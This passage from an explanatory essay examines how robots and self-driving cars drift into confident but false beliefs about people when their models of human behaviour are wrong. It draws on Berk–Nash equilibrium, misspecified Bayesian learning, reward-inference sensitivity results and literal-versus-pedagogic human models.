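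Statisticians have known since the 1960s where a belief goes under these conditions. The result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts observations that come from some other source. If q(y) is the true probability of reaction y and p(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible reactions. The divergence is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth and grows as the hypothesis gives less probability to things that often happen. For drivers who accelerate with probability 0.9, it is 0.04 for the "hurried" hypothesis and 1.15 for the "flexible" one. "Hurried" is much the closer of the two, even when the driver is flexible.

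The difference between these divergences is 1.11, which is also the drift per nudge. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why the two are equal. Over many observations, the log-odds between two hypotheses grow by the difference in their divergences times the number of observations. Bayes' rule therefore eliminates the hypothesis further from the truth, even if the remaining one is also false.

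Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data a belief based on an incorrect model settles on a limited set of hypotheses, possibly more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to far more flexible models and found that the belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. According to Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, the probability of the other hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much closer the best hypothesis is to the truth than its rivals. More data therefore makes the car confident in the closest hypothesis even when that hypothesis is wrong.

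Adding types to the model wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose engineers notice that many drivers accelerate more often than the model allows, and add a "very hurried" type who accelerates with probability 0.9. If this matches the drivers' reactions exactly, the car will predict those reactions well but eventually become certain that every driver is very hurried, including the flexible ones. Much the same would happen with the original two types if both hurried and flexible drivers had learned to accelerate with probability 0.8. A flexible driver's reactions would then match the "hurried" hypothesis exactly, and no amount of data on her accelerations could reveal the mistake.

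A different problem appears when two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate it with Berk's example of a fair coin and an observer who thinks that the probability of heads must be either 0.25 or 0.75. Neither hypothesis fits better, so the observer's log-odds wander at random, and the belief keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. The car's belief would swing in the same way if a flexible driver had learned to accelerate at half of its nudges. After 100 nudges, the car would have a 76 per cent chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of one type or the other, and it would be as likely to be wrong as right.

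The simplest versions of these theorems assume that observations come independently from one unchanging source, which is reasonable for a driver whose habits have settled. While she is still learning, the hypothesis closest to her behaviour can change from week to week, and the car's belief follows with a delay that depends on how much old evidence it has stored.

### How learning changes what a reaction means

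Learning doesn't always remove all the information from a reaction. The table gives four cases, again with invented numbers. In each case, the driver accelerates three times, and the car arrives at a probability of 0.985 using the original response model. The last column shows the average information one nudge would give an observer who started at even odds and knew how drivers really respond.

| What drivers have learned | Hurried drivers accelerate | Flexible drivers accelerate | Correct belief in "hurried" after three accelerations | Real information in one nudge |
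|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.28 bits |
| Reaction is less informative | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.09 bits |
| Reaction is uninformative | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Reaction has reversed its meaning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.28 bits |

In the second row, some flexible drivers have learned to accelerate and others still make room. An acceleration is still weak evidence that a driver is hurried, but the car treats it as strong evidence. If flexible drivers accelerate at fewer than half of the nudges, the car still tends towards the right type in the long run, although more slowly than it should. Above half, it tends towards the wrong type. A modest change in drivers' habits can therefore take the car from being overconfident to being usually wrong about flexible drivers.

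The third row is *pooling*, where people of different types respond the same way, so their responses no longer distinguish them. The hider in the hide-and-seek simulation did something similar when she made the same evasive move whatever her route. Under pooling, the car still classifies hurried drivers correctly, but only because it classifies nearly everyone as hurried.

The meaning of a driver's response could reverse if hurried and flexible drivers learned different lessons from the same car. Hurried drivers might discover that the quickest way past it is to let it in at once and then overtake. Flexible drivers might discover that accelerating a little opens a gap behind them, which the car can use. I know of no study that documents this pattern, but neither lesson is far-fetched. The reversal would be worse than pooling because the car would tend to misjudge both types.

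Reversal is also easier to repair, because the reactions contain as much information as before. Refitting the response model to current drivers would recover all of it. With pooling, refitting would stop the car from becoming falsely certain, but its belief would stay at 0.5 however often it nudged, and it would need a different probe to learn the driver's type.

### Why probing makes the error worse

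A car that only watches traffic can also misread drivers if its model of their behaviour is outdated. A probing car relies on its model more because it uses the model both to choose its probes and to interpret drivers' responses.

Before the first nudge, the car assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of the two driver types, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Under its model, either reaction will raise the probability of one type to 80 per cent, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The car therefore expects to gain 0.28 bits of information from the nudge. If drivers pool, meaning both types react the same way, the actual gain is zero.

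The car won't detect the shortfall from its own records. After three accelerations its uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.11, so by that measure the probes appear to have worked very well. The expected gain from another nudge also falls, to 0.18 bits after one acceleration, 0.07 after two and 0.02 after three. At that point almost any interference with the task is enough to make the planner stop probing, and the car acts on its false belief.

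Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace this weakness to the formula for expected information gain. The formula uses the same model to predict which reactions are likely and to work out what each would imply. If the model is wrong, the formula can favour experiments that falsely appear highly informative. Abdulsamad and colleagues analyse the problem as a game against an opponent who controls how the world really responds. An unrestricted opponent would make the responses independent of whatever the experimenter wants to know, reducing the real gain to zero. Drivers who pool produce the same outcome without intending to defeat the car.

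A fixed response model can also lead the car to choose the less informative probe. Suppose the car could drift very slightly within its own lane. In its model, hurried drivers respond to this by accelerating with probability 0.6 and flexible drivers with probability 0.4, so the expected information gain is only 0.03 bits. The car chooses the nudge because its model predicts about ten times as much information from it. But drivers have learned that accelerating makes the car retreat from a nudge, and they may have learned nothing about the slight drift because it never led to anything they cared about. If so, the nudge provides no information, while the drift still provides 0.03 bits.

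This is likely whenever a planner looks for sharp predicted contrasts, as Sadigh and colleagues' car and the kitchen robot do. A sharp contrast in the model can reflect a real difference between people or an error in the model, and a planner that searches for the largest contrasts will tend to find both kinds. In driving, people may also notice and learn about the most dramatic probes first.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to show how much the choice of questions can distort what a program infers. In one set of simulations, a program estimated simulated people's attitudes to risk by offering each of them a series of gambles to accept or refuse. The program either chose the most informative gamble at each step or picked one at random from a list of 200. It assumed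 that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, as the model assumed, the information-seeking method and random questions ended up predicting their choices equally well, but the information-seeking method got there sooner. Sloman and colleagues then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, using settings that expected utility theory couldn't imitate. Over 100 questions, the information-seeking method made systematically worse predictions than random questions did. This disadvantage generally grew with the gap between the assumed theory and the true one.

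These simulated people had stable preferences and learned nothing from the questions, so the experiment isolates the effect of choosing questions with a wrong model. It measured how well the program predicted choices across the whole list of gambles, which differs somewhat from identifying a driver's type. Even so, the result suggests that informative questions can do harm, not just waste time.

Sloman and colleagues also found that the harm shrinks if the program assumes that people's choices are noisier than they are. In the driving example, a more cautious model might give hurried and flexible drivers probabilities of accelerating of 0.65 and 0.35. Three accelerations would then raise the car's belief that the driver is hurried to 0.86 instead of 0.985, and the drift would fall from 1.11 to 0.50 per nudge. This helps if the car nudges only two or three times, but the drift is still towards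 the wrong type, so after enough nudges the car would still become falsely certain.

Choosing data with a wrong model doesn't always make matters worse. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a model's predictions into parts. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction that any version of the model could make, and f̂ the prediction it makes after learning from the chosen data. Averaged over the situations where the predictions will matter,

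(f̂ − f\*)² = (f̄ − f\*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 · (f̄ − f\*) · (f̂ − f̄)

The first term on the right is the error that no data can remove, and the second is the error from imperfect learning. The last term is positive when these two errors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The total error therefore grows if the chosen data push the model further in the direction in which it is already wrong, while the errors partly cancel if the data push it the other way.

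A car that happened to favour probes that drivers hadn't adapted to could therefore do better than one that probed at random. Expected information gain does not steer the car towards such probes, as Tang and colleagues point out, so any benefit would be luck.

### When behaviour and belief sustain each other

In practice, the car's behaviour helps create the driver habits we have so far taken as given. Each time a driver accelerates, the car becomes more confident that she is in a hurry, which makes it more likely to retreat. She learns from each retreat that accelerating works. Once the chance of a retreat is high enough for her to take the risk, she accelerates more often, and the car becomes even more confident that she is in a hurry.

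Suppose the car's policy is either to retreat whenever the driver accelerates or to hold its position at the edge of the lane until there is room. Retreating is better with a hurried driver, and holding is better with a flexible one. Now take a flexible driver who accelerates with probability 0.9 if the car's policy is to retreat and 0.2 if its policy is to hold.

If the car retreats, she usually accelerates. "Hurried" then fits her reactions best, and a car that believes she is hurried should retreat. If the car holds, she usually makes room, so "flexible" fits best and the car should keep holding. Each policy therefore produces evidence that justifies continuing it, but only holding leads the car to a true belief about her.

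Esponda and Pouzo call this kind of situation a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. It requires that everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and that those beliefs are limited to the hypotheses in their model that come closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is averaged over the situations that people's actual behaviour produces, so a change in behaviour can change which hypothesis is closest. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, by contrast, requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if people learn with wrong models and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

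The example has one such equilibrium with a false belief and one with a true belief, and which one the car reaches depends on chance and its initial policy. Suppose that the driver adjusts immediately to the car's current policy, that the car retreats when its belief favours "hurried" and holds when it favours "flexible", and that it keeps nudging. The car then has a 91 per cent chance of settling permanently on the belief that this flexible driver is hurried if it retreats while undecided, compared with 23 per cent if it holds. Real drivers adjust more slowly, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a robot's behaviour while it is unsure could greatly affect whether it ends up with a false belief.

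The false equilibrium is also hard to leave. A driver who makes room once reduces the odds on "hurried" by a factor of four, but the next few accelerations restore them. Esponda and Pouzo show that an equilibrium is stable in this sense if the best-fitting beliefs leave only one best action. They also show that a learner who assumes its own actions don't affect what it observes has some chance of getting stuck in any such equilibrium, whatever its initial beliefs, provided they ruled nothing out. The car is such a learner, because its response model doesn't account for whether the car tends to retreat or hold.

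In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples of such a trap, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then sees him perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But she criticises mostly after poor performances, and the next one is usually better because poor performances are unusual. After praise, the next one is usually worse. She doesn't allow for this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and she becomes too critical. Her evidence appears stronger the more selectively she criticises poor work.

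The instructor thinks she causes changes that would have happened anyway. The car makes the opposite mistake by treating a habit the driver learned from the car's own retreats as part of her character. Both the instructor and the car apply Bayes' rule correctly to genuine evidence.

Some loops never settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe a shop that can charge a price of 2 or 10 and misunderstands how demand depends on price. After charging the low price for a while, it infers from its sales that the high price would earn more. After charging the high price, it infers the opposite, so it switches back and forth indefinitely. A probing car could do the same if people became more generous towards it when it retreats and more aggressive when it holds. After retreating for a while, the car would conclude that drivers are flexible and start to hold. It would then conclude that they are hurried and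 start to retreat again. Sadigh and colleagues raise a similar worry, that probing might make defensive drivers aggressive.

Esponda and Pouzo note that Berk–Nash equilibrium is limited to people who respond to how others behave without trying to influence what others learn. The drivers in this example fit that description because they know only that accelerating makes the car go away. A driver who understood how the car forms its belief could try to manipulate that belief, and the outcome might then not be a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

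### When the error does no harm

A false belief about the driver does no harm if the robot car would act the same way with a true one. For example, if the gap ahead of her is too short for any car, the robot car should give way whichever type of driver she is.

The car's false belief often leaves its decision unchanged, because crashes are much worse than delays. Suppose the penalty for retreating is 1, for the time spent waiting. The penalty for holding is 0 if the driver is flexible, since she will make room once she sees that the car is staying, and averages 20 if she is hurried. The car should then retreat whenever it assigns a probability above 0.05 to the driver being hurried. When drivers pool, the correct probability is 0.5 and the car's estimate is 0.985, so it should retreat either way. The error would change this decision only if the average penalty for holding against a hurried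 driver were less than twice the penalty for retreating.

The false belief gives the car less reason to look for a better test. At the correct belief of 0.5, knowing the driver's type would save half a unit of waiting on average, because the car could go ahead of every flexible driver. At 0.985, the saving appears to be only 0.015 units. The overconfident car therefore keeps giving way to drivers who would have let it in, whereas a car with the correct belief might try another kind of probe.

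A learner can also be wrong about the world but right about the part that affects its decision. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income but thinks that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. If she models the tax as a fixed amount plus a constant share of income, the best-fitting rate equals the true average rate on extra income around the level she earns. She needs only that rate to decide how hard to work, so her choice is optimal. If she instead models the tax as only a fixed share of income, she underestimates the tax on extra income and works too much.

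Similarly, a hurried driver who often meets a self-driving car that holds its position may learn that accelerating gains her nothing, and start to make room. The car will then classify her as flexible. This classification is wrong, but the car will predict her reactions fairly well and merge without trouble as long as it keeps holding its position. If a software update made it give way more readily, she could go back to accelerating.

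Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, looked for general conditions under which an agent can complete its task as well as possible even though its assumed types are wrong. Their condition uses probabilistic bisimulation, a formal notion of two processes matching step by step. Roughly, the agent's predictions under its assumed types must match what really happens in this way as it works towards its goal. For robots that infer a person's goal, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred goal stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

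A car that mistakes flexible drivers for hurried ones wastes time and may hold up the cars behind it, but mistaking a hurried driver for a flexible one may lead it to move into her path. This second mistake could arise if hurried drivers learned to let the car in and overtake it later, because the car would become confident that they are flexible. If it then relied on that belief somewhere the lesson doesn't apply, such as a junction where a hurried driver can't overtake afterwards, it could pull out in front of someone who doesn't intend to slow down.

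## How far errors in a human model can distort the inferred goal

The car misjudges a flexible driver who accelerates at 90 per cent of nudges because its model predicts 20 per cent, which is a large error. Most models are wrong by less than that, but no model of how people respond will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error can distort the car's conclusion. Hong and colleagues proved that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong conclusion or a badly wrong one.

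The robot in their analysis estimates θ, one or more numbers that describe the person's goal, instead of choosing between a few types. For example, θ might be how much a driver cares about keeping her place. The robot picks the value that makes the person's observed actions most likely under its model. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the goal by the squared distance between the estimated θ and the true one.

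### A tiny bias with a large effect

The pessimistic theorem concerns people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model of such a person and any set of observed actions, the squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half its maximum, however small a limit is placed on the model's error in every situation. This can happen even when the observed actions are the ones the person was most likely to take.

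In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes her preference. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. When she picks 1, the robot infers that her θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are vastly more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number in a very narrow window around 1. If the window is narrow enough, they still almost never pick a number in it, so the model describes them nearly perfectly. Yet a pick in the window is much stronger evidence of a θ below 0.001 than of any other θ, so the robot has placed her at the wrong end of the scale.

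Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions. If a driver can only accelerate or make room and the divergence is very small, she does each about as often as the model predicts.

### When the error stays small

Their optimistic theorem puts a limit on the error:

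average of (θ̂ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

θ̂ is the robot's estimate and θ\* is the true value. The average on the left is over the data the robot might collect, and the average on the right is over the situations the person actually gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

The reasoning is simplest with unlimited data, where the true θ falls short of a perfect fit only by the divergence. The robot's estimate can therefore fit better than the true θ by at most the divergence. An estimate at distance d from the true θ must fit better by at least c·d²/2, so c·d²/2 can't exceed the divergence. Because the distance is squared, cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the limit on the distance only to a tenth.

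This can be applied to the nudging car by replacing its two driver types with a scale of hurriedness, θ, from −1.39 to 1.39, and setting the model's probability of accelerating to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The ends of the scale match the old types, with a 20 and 80 per cent chance of accelerating, and c is 0.16. If a driver at the flexible end really accelerates 25 per cent of the time, the limit on the car's error is 0.30 and the actual error is 0.29, about a tenth of the scale. If she has learned to accelerate 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 3.8, which is longer than the scale, and the car places her at the hurried end. The limit stops being useful once she accelerates more than about 71 per cent of the time.

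The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that exactly one goal best explains the data people's real behaviour produces. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c as θ changes, both in the model and in people's real behaviour. An action may therefore become more likely and then less likely as θ rises, but its probability can't rise again after that. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to this second assumption, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is low or high but not when it is in between.

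Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a robot's model of a person affect the goal it infers, using simulated people with various biases. In three grid mazes, the robot had to estimate how much a distant goal was worth to someone who either underestimated a 30 per cent chance of slipping off course or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, it had to infer the landing pad's position from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly. The researchers also recorded 10 real players, trained a program to imitate them as a group, and gave the robot a series of models that matched that program increasingly closely. In every test, a smaller divergence between the robot's model and the behaviour it modelled went with a smaller error in the inferred goal.

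These experiments are more reassuring than the formal guarantees for particular biases. If a person misjudges the chance of slipping, the theorem limits the divergence to 2·A·R/(1 − γ)² times the size of her misjudgement, where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the weight she gives each step relative to the one before. With the mazes' five actions, a reward of 3 and γ of 0.98, that limit is 75,000 times the size of her misjudgement.

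### A person who has the inference in mind

The real players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, a mistake they would have made whether or not a robot was drawing conclusions from their flying. The simulated learners were learning about the game and learned nothing about the robot.

A driver who wants to keep her place changes her behaviour when the car nudges, which is when the car collects its evidence. Hong and colleagues dismissed their pessimistic theorem because a bias would rarely fall on exactly the observed actions. Hers does, because acting differently at those moments helps her keep her place. Her deviation also doesn't have to be small, so she doesn't need to confine it to narrow windows as the theorem does.

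Averaging can also hide the problem. Suppose she drives exactly as the model predicts except at nudges, which take up one moment in 100. Her divergence of 1.15 at the nudges shrinks to an average of 0.0115 over all her driving, and an engineer who checked the model against a day's recordings would think it excellent. But that small average doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred goal, because the theorem requires the curvature c to be above zero in every situation. On an open road, hurried and flexible drivers behave alike, so c is zero there. The model has to be accurate in the few situations where drivers' goals affect how they drive, which are the situations a probing car seeks out.

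Pooling violates both assumptions because no single goal explains drivers' reactions best, and the probability of each reaction is flat instead of curved. The second assumption would also fail if only the most hurried drivers learned to let the car in and then overtake it. Making room would then be common at both ends of the scale and rare in the middle, much like going up in the counterexample.

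### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, examined larger errors. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then compared a robot's inferences under a human model that included the bias with its inferences under a model that assumed noisy rationality. They scored each belief by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal, so lower scores are better.

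In a simulated driving task, a driver approached other cars with one of four possible goals, and a robot tried to infer which. Lower scores were better, and a robot that learned nothing would score 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their goal, so a robot with the correct model scored 1.383. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged, and a robot with the correct model scored 0.690. The drivers' short-sightedness therefore made their goals easier to infer, provided that the robot knew about it.

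When the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences became much worse, both in the driving task and in a set of randomly generated problems. The harm from the wrong model was far greater than the differences between one bias and another, and in some cases the robot would have done better to keep its initial belief than to learn from the person's behaviour. In a small gridworld, for example, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her horizon. The robot assumes that she considered both, and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

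The nudging car can also do worse by learning from drivers' accelerations than by ignoring them. If it never nudged, it would keep even odds on whether a driver was hurried or flexible, which gives a log loss of 0.69. When both types of driver have learned to accelerate, its average log loss after three accelerations is 2.1.

Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model often helps. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted, but was wrong about how far ahead she planned or what form her short-sightedness took, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. They also found that biases can make people more informative, but this depends on people with different goals behaving more differently from each other. It is less likely to carry over to a driver who exploits the car, because a flexible driver gains by behaving like a hurried one.

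### Options the robot does not know about

A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. Under noisy rationality, the meaning of a choice depends on the alternatives the person passed up. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

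One study simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, while a robot inferred how much each person minded lava and long walks. It measured loss as how much worse the robot's own route was, by the person's true goal, than the route the robot would have chosen if it had known the person's real options. The average loss was about zero when the person and the robot's model each had routes the other lacked but the best route was open to the person. It was 0.23 when the model contained all the person's routes plus a better one that the person didn't have. It was 2.06 when the person lacked the best route and also had routes missing from the model. The typical loss was zero in every case, so this high average came from a few large losses among 24 trials, the largest of which was 24.7.

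In those disasters, the robot updated towards the opposite of the truth. One simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's model was shorter and had less lava, so her choice looked like the worst available. The robot concluded that she wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

A driver who has learned that a car always yields gains the option of going first safely. The 2016 driving model omits this option. It assumes she takes the car's planned movements as given, so pulling out can only lead to a possible conflict and can't make the car change its plan to let her through.

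An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the car is trying to infer whether a driver at a four-way stop is careful or reckless. For either type, going first without a conflict is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, but a conflict is worth −19 to a careful driver and −1 to a reckless one. The car's model assumes she expects it to yield half the time. Going first then has an expected value of −9 for a careful driver and 0 for a reckless one, so the noisily rational model gives them probabilities of about 0.0001 and 0.5 of pulling out. If the car starts at even odds and she pulls out, it becomes more than 99.9 per cent certain that she is reckless.

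If she actually knows that the car yields 99 per cent of the time, going first is worth 0.80 to her if she is careful and 0.98 if she is reckless. She then pulls out with probability 0.69 if careful and 0.73 if reckless, so the correct probability that she is reckless, given that she pulled out, is 0.51. Pulling out is almost no evidence of recklessness, but the car treats it as near proof and is therefore wrong about her if she is careful.

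Freedman and colleagues leave out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can then tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe plan. The car can't detect its error this way when this driver pulls out, because its model already includes that movement and is wrong only about what happens next. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which for this car would need to include its own habit of stopping.

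### Stricter tests of the standard models

The missing option is also an error about dynamics, meaning how the world changes after an action. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors the usual models of behaviour can tolerate with unlimited data. With the noisily rational model, the robot still infers a goal whose best actions are correct if people take their truly best actions most often and every other action sometimes. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. None of the standard models can guarantee a goal with the correct best actions if the robot has the dynamics wrong.

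Those results treat an inferred goal as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is on a scale from 0, when two goals rank all plans identically, to 1. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using the distance between parameters instead. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing which plans a person prefers, and two goals with tiny rewards can have similar parameters but rank all plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that several goals usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and that nobody has shown strong log-concavity to be typical.

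By their measure, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can produce an error in the goal close to 1. For example, a driver who barely cares whether she goes first might accelerate at 51 per cent of nudges if she slightly prefers to go first, and at 49 per cent if she slightly prefers to make room. A model that is wrong by two percentage points can get her preference backwards, though she loses little from the mistake because the preference is so faint. Their result on dynamics is more troubling, because the error in the goal can be at least 0.5 however slightly the robot misjudges what her actions lead to.

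Hong and colleagues found only small errors in the inferred goal when simulated people misjudged the dynamics, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's results. The two studies differ mostly in what the robot has to learn. In Hong and colleagues' mazes, only one number in the goal was unknown, whereas Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that some of their negative results may disappear if the robot considers fewer goals, as long as the true one is among them. A car that sorts drivers into a few types is closer to the mazes, but the four-way stop example shows that wrong dynamics can cause a large error even with only two types.

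### Fixed habits and people who react

All these results describe the person by a fixed rule that turns goals into behaviour, as does *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In one of its examples, a learner mistakes how promising a situation is for how good it is in itself. The resulting policy earns −1 per step on average, although the best policy earns a positive amount. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose the conditions in which an expert demonstrates a task, but the expert does not adjust her demonstrations to what the robot will infer. If she departs from the model, for instance by being noisier than assumed, the paper's guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal behaviour.

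Other recent work lets the person react to what the robot does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) covers cases such as a vehicle and a pedestrian at an intersection, where the learner's behaviour affects the person's and their goals may differ in any way. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader, such as a ranger planning patrols, who tries out policies to learn what a follower, such as a poacher, wants. They prove that watching responses to a single policy can fail to reveal the follower's goal, however long the leader watches. If the leader chooses informative policies, its loss from not knowing that goal shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K observations. But they assume that the follower simply gives a noisily rational response to each policy and that the leader models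 this response correctly. The theorem therefore would not cover a poacher who avoided a favourite spot for a week to draw the patrols away.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that behaviour stays the same over time. An observer watches someone who is still learning, and whose average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer does almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest action is her best one. But no method can reliably recover her full reward function from such behaviour. Similarly, a car that watched a driver learn could discover that accelerating is her best reply to its nudges without finding out how much she minds giving way. The observer in these proofs only watches, so the person has nothing to gain by misleading it.

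A few papers consider a person who reacts to the inference itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns designers to expect well-meaning users to depart from expert behaviour to inform the robot. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a program searches for demonstrations that manipulate a standard method of inferring goals. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analyse a game in which one player knows the true objective and can hide it from an opponent who is trying to infer it. They work out how both should play when their interests are completely opposed. This is a different problem from bounding the error of a robot that doesn't expect anyone to hide anything. Such a bound would have to account for what the person gains and loses by misleading the robot, since those determine how far she will depart from the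 robot's model of her.

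## When a partner answers in order to steer the robot

A person who shares the robot's goal gains nothing by misleading it, but she may do so by accident when she tries to teach it, as the courteous driver does when she brakes harder than necessary.

### Teaching a robot that doesn't expect a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two mistakes a robot can make about someone who shares its goal. It can assume the person is simply doing the task when they are trying to teach it, or the reverse.

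In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to find out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is fine too, a literal person, who only wants to get across, uses each surface half the time. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine to walk on, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of one third that the grass is fine. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. A literal robot watching a teacher is therefore too hesitant. A pedagogic robot watching a literal person does worse, because it becomes certain that the grass is not fine, which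 is false a third of the time.

A pedagogic car could make the same mistake on a motorway. It would expect any driver who wanted to let it in to brake conspicuously, so it would misread ordinary, gentle slowing as reluctance.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when both sides share a payoff, the first mistake is never worse than the second. Write H₀ for a literal person and H₁ for a pedagogic one, R₀ for a robot that expects a literal person and R₁ for one that expects a teacher. U(H, R) is the payoff they share, such as the accuracy of the robot's final guess. Then

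U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best possible reply to a teacher, so R₀ can't do better with her. The second holds because the teacher chose her behaviour to suit a literal robot, so the pair do at least as well as they would if she ignored the robot. The third holds because R₀ is the best reply to a literal person. Together, the second and third inequalities show that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This is true even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as she does no worse than she would by acting literally.

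The middle step of the proof requires the person and the robot to share a payoff. A person with different interests changes her behaviour to raise her own payoff, which may lower the robot's. For example, the car that nudges once to learn whether a driver is hurried or flexible guesses right 80 per cent of the time while drivers follow its model. After both types have learned to accelerate at nine nudges in ten, it guesses right half the time. The drivers now respond to the car in a way that serves them better, but the car's accuracy has fallen, and the proof requires it to hold steady or rise. The theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to think that literal interpretation is safe with people who exploit the robot.

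### What happened with real teachers

The theorem also leaves open whether the pedagogic robot is better in practice when people really are teaching, as the first inequality implies it should be. Milli and Dragan checked this with recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost people 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people only had to earn points for themselves. In the other, people learned that someone else would watch their demonstration and use it in a different grid to earn them a bonus. People in this second condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

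The robots then inferred the reward function from the recordings. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with teachers, though this difference was not statistically significant. Expecting a teacher therefore brought no detectable benefit, even though the pedagogic model came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these demonstrations.

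Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two in that simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

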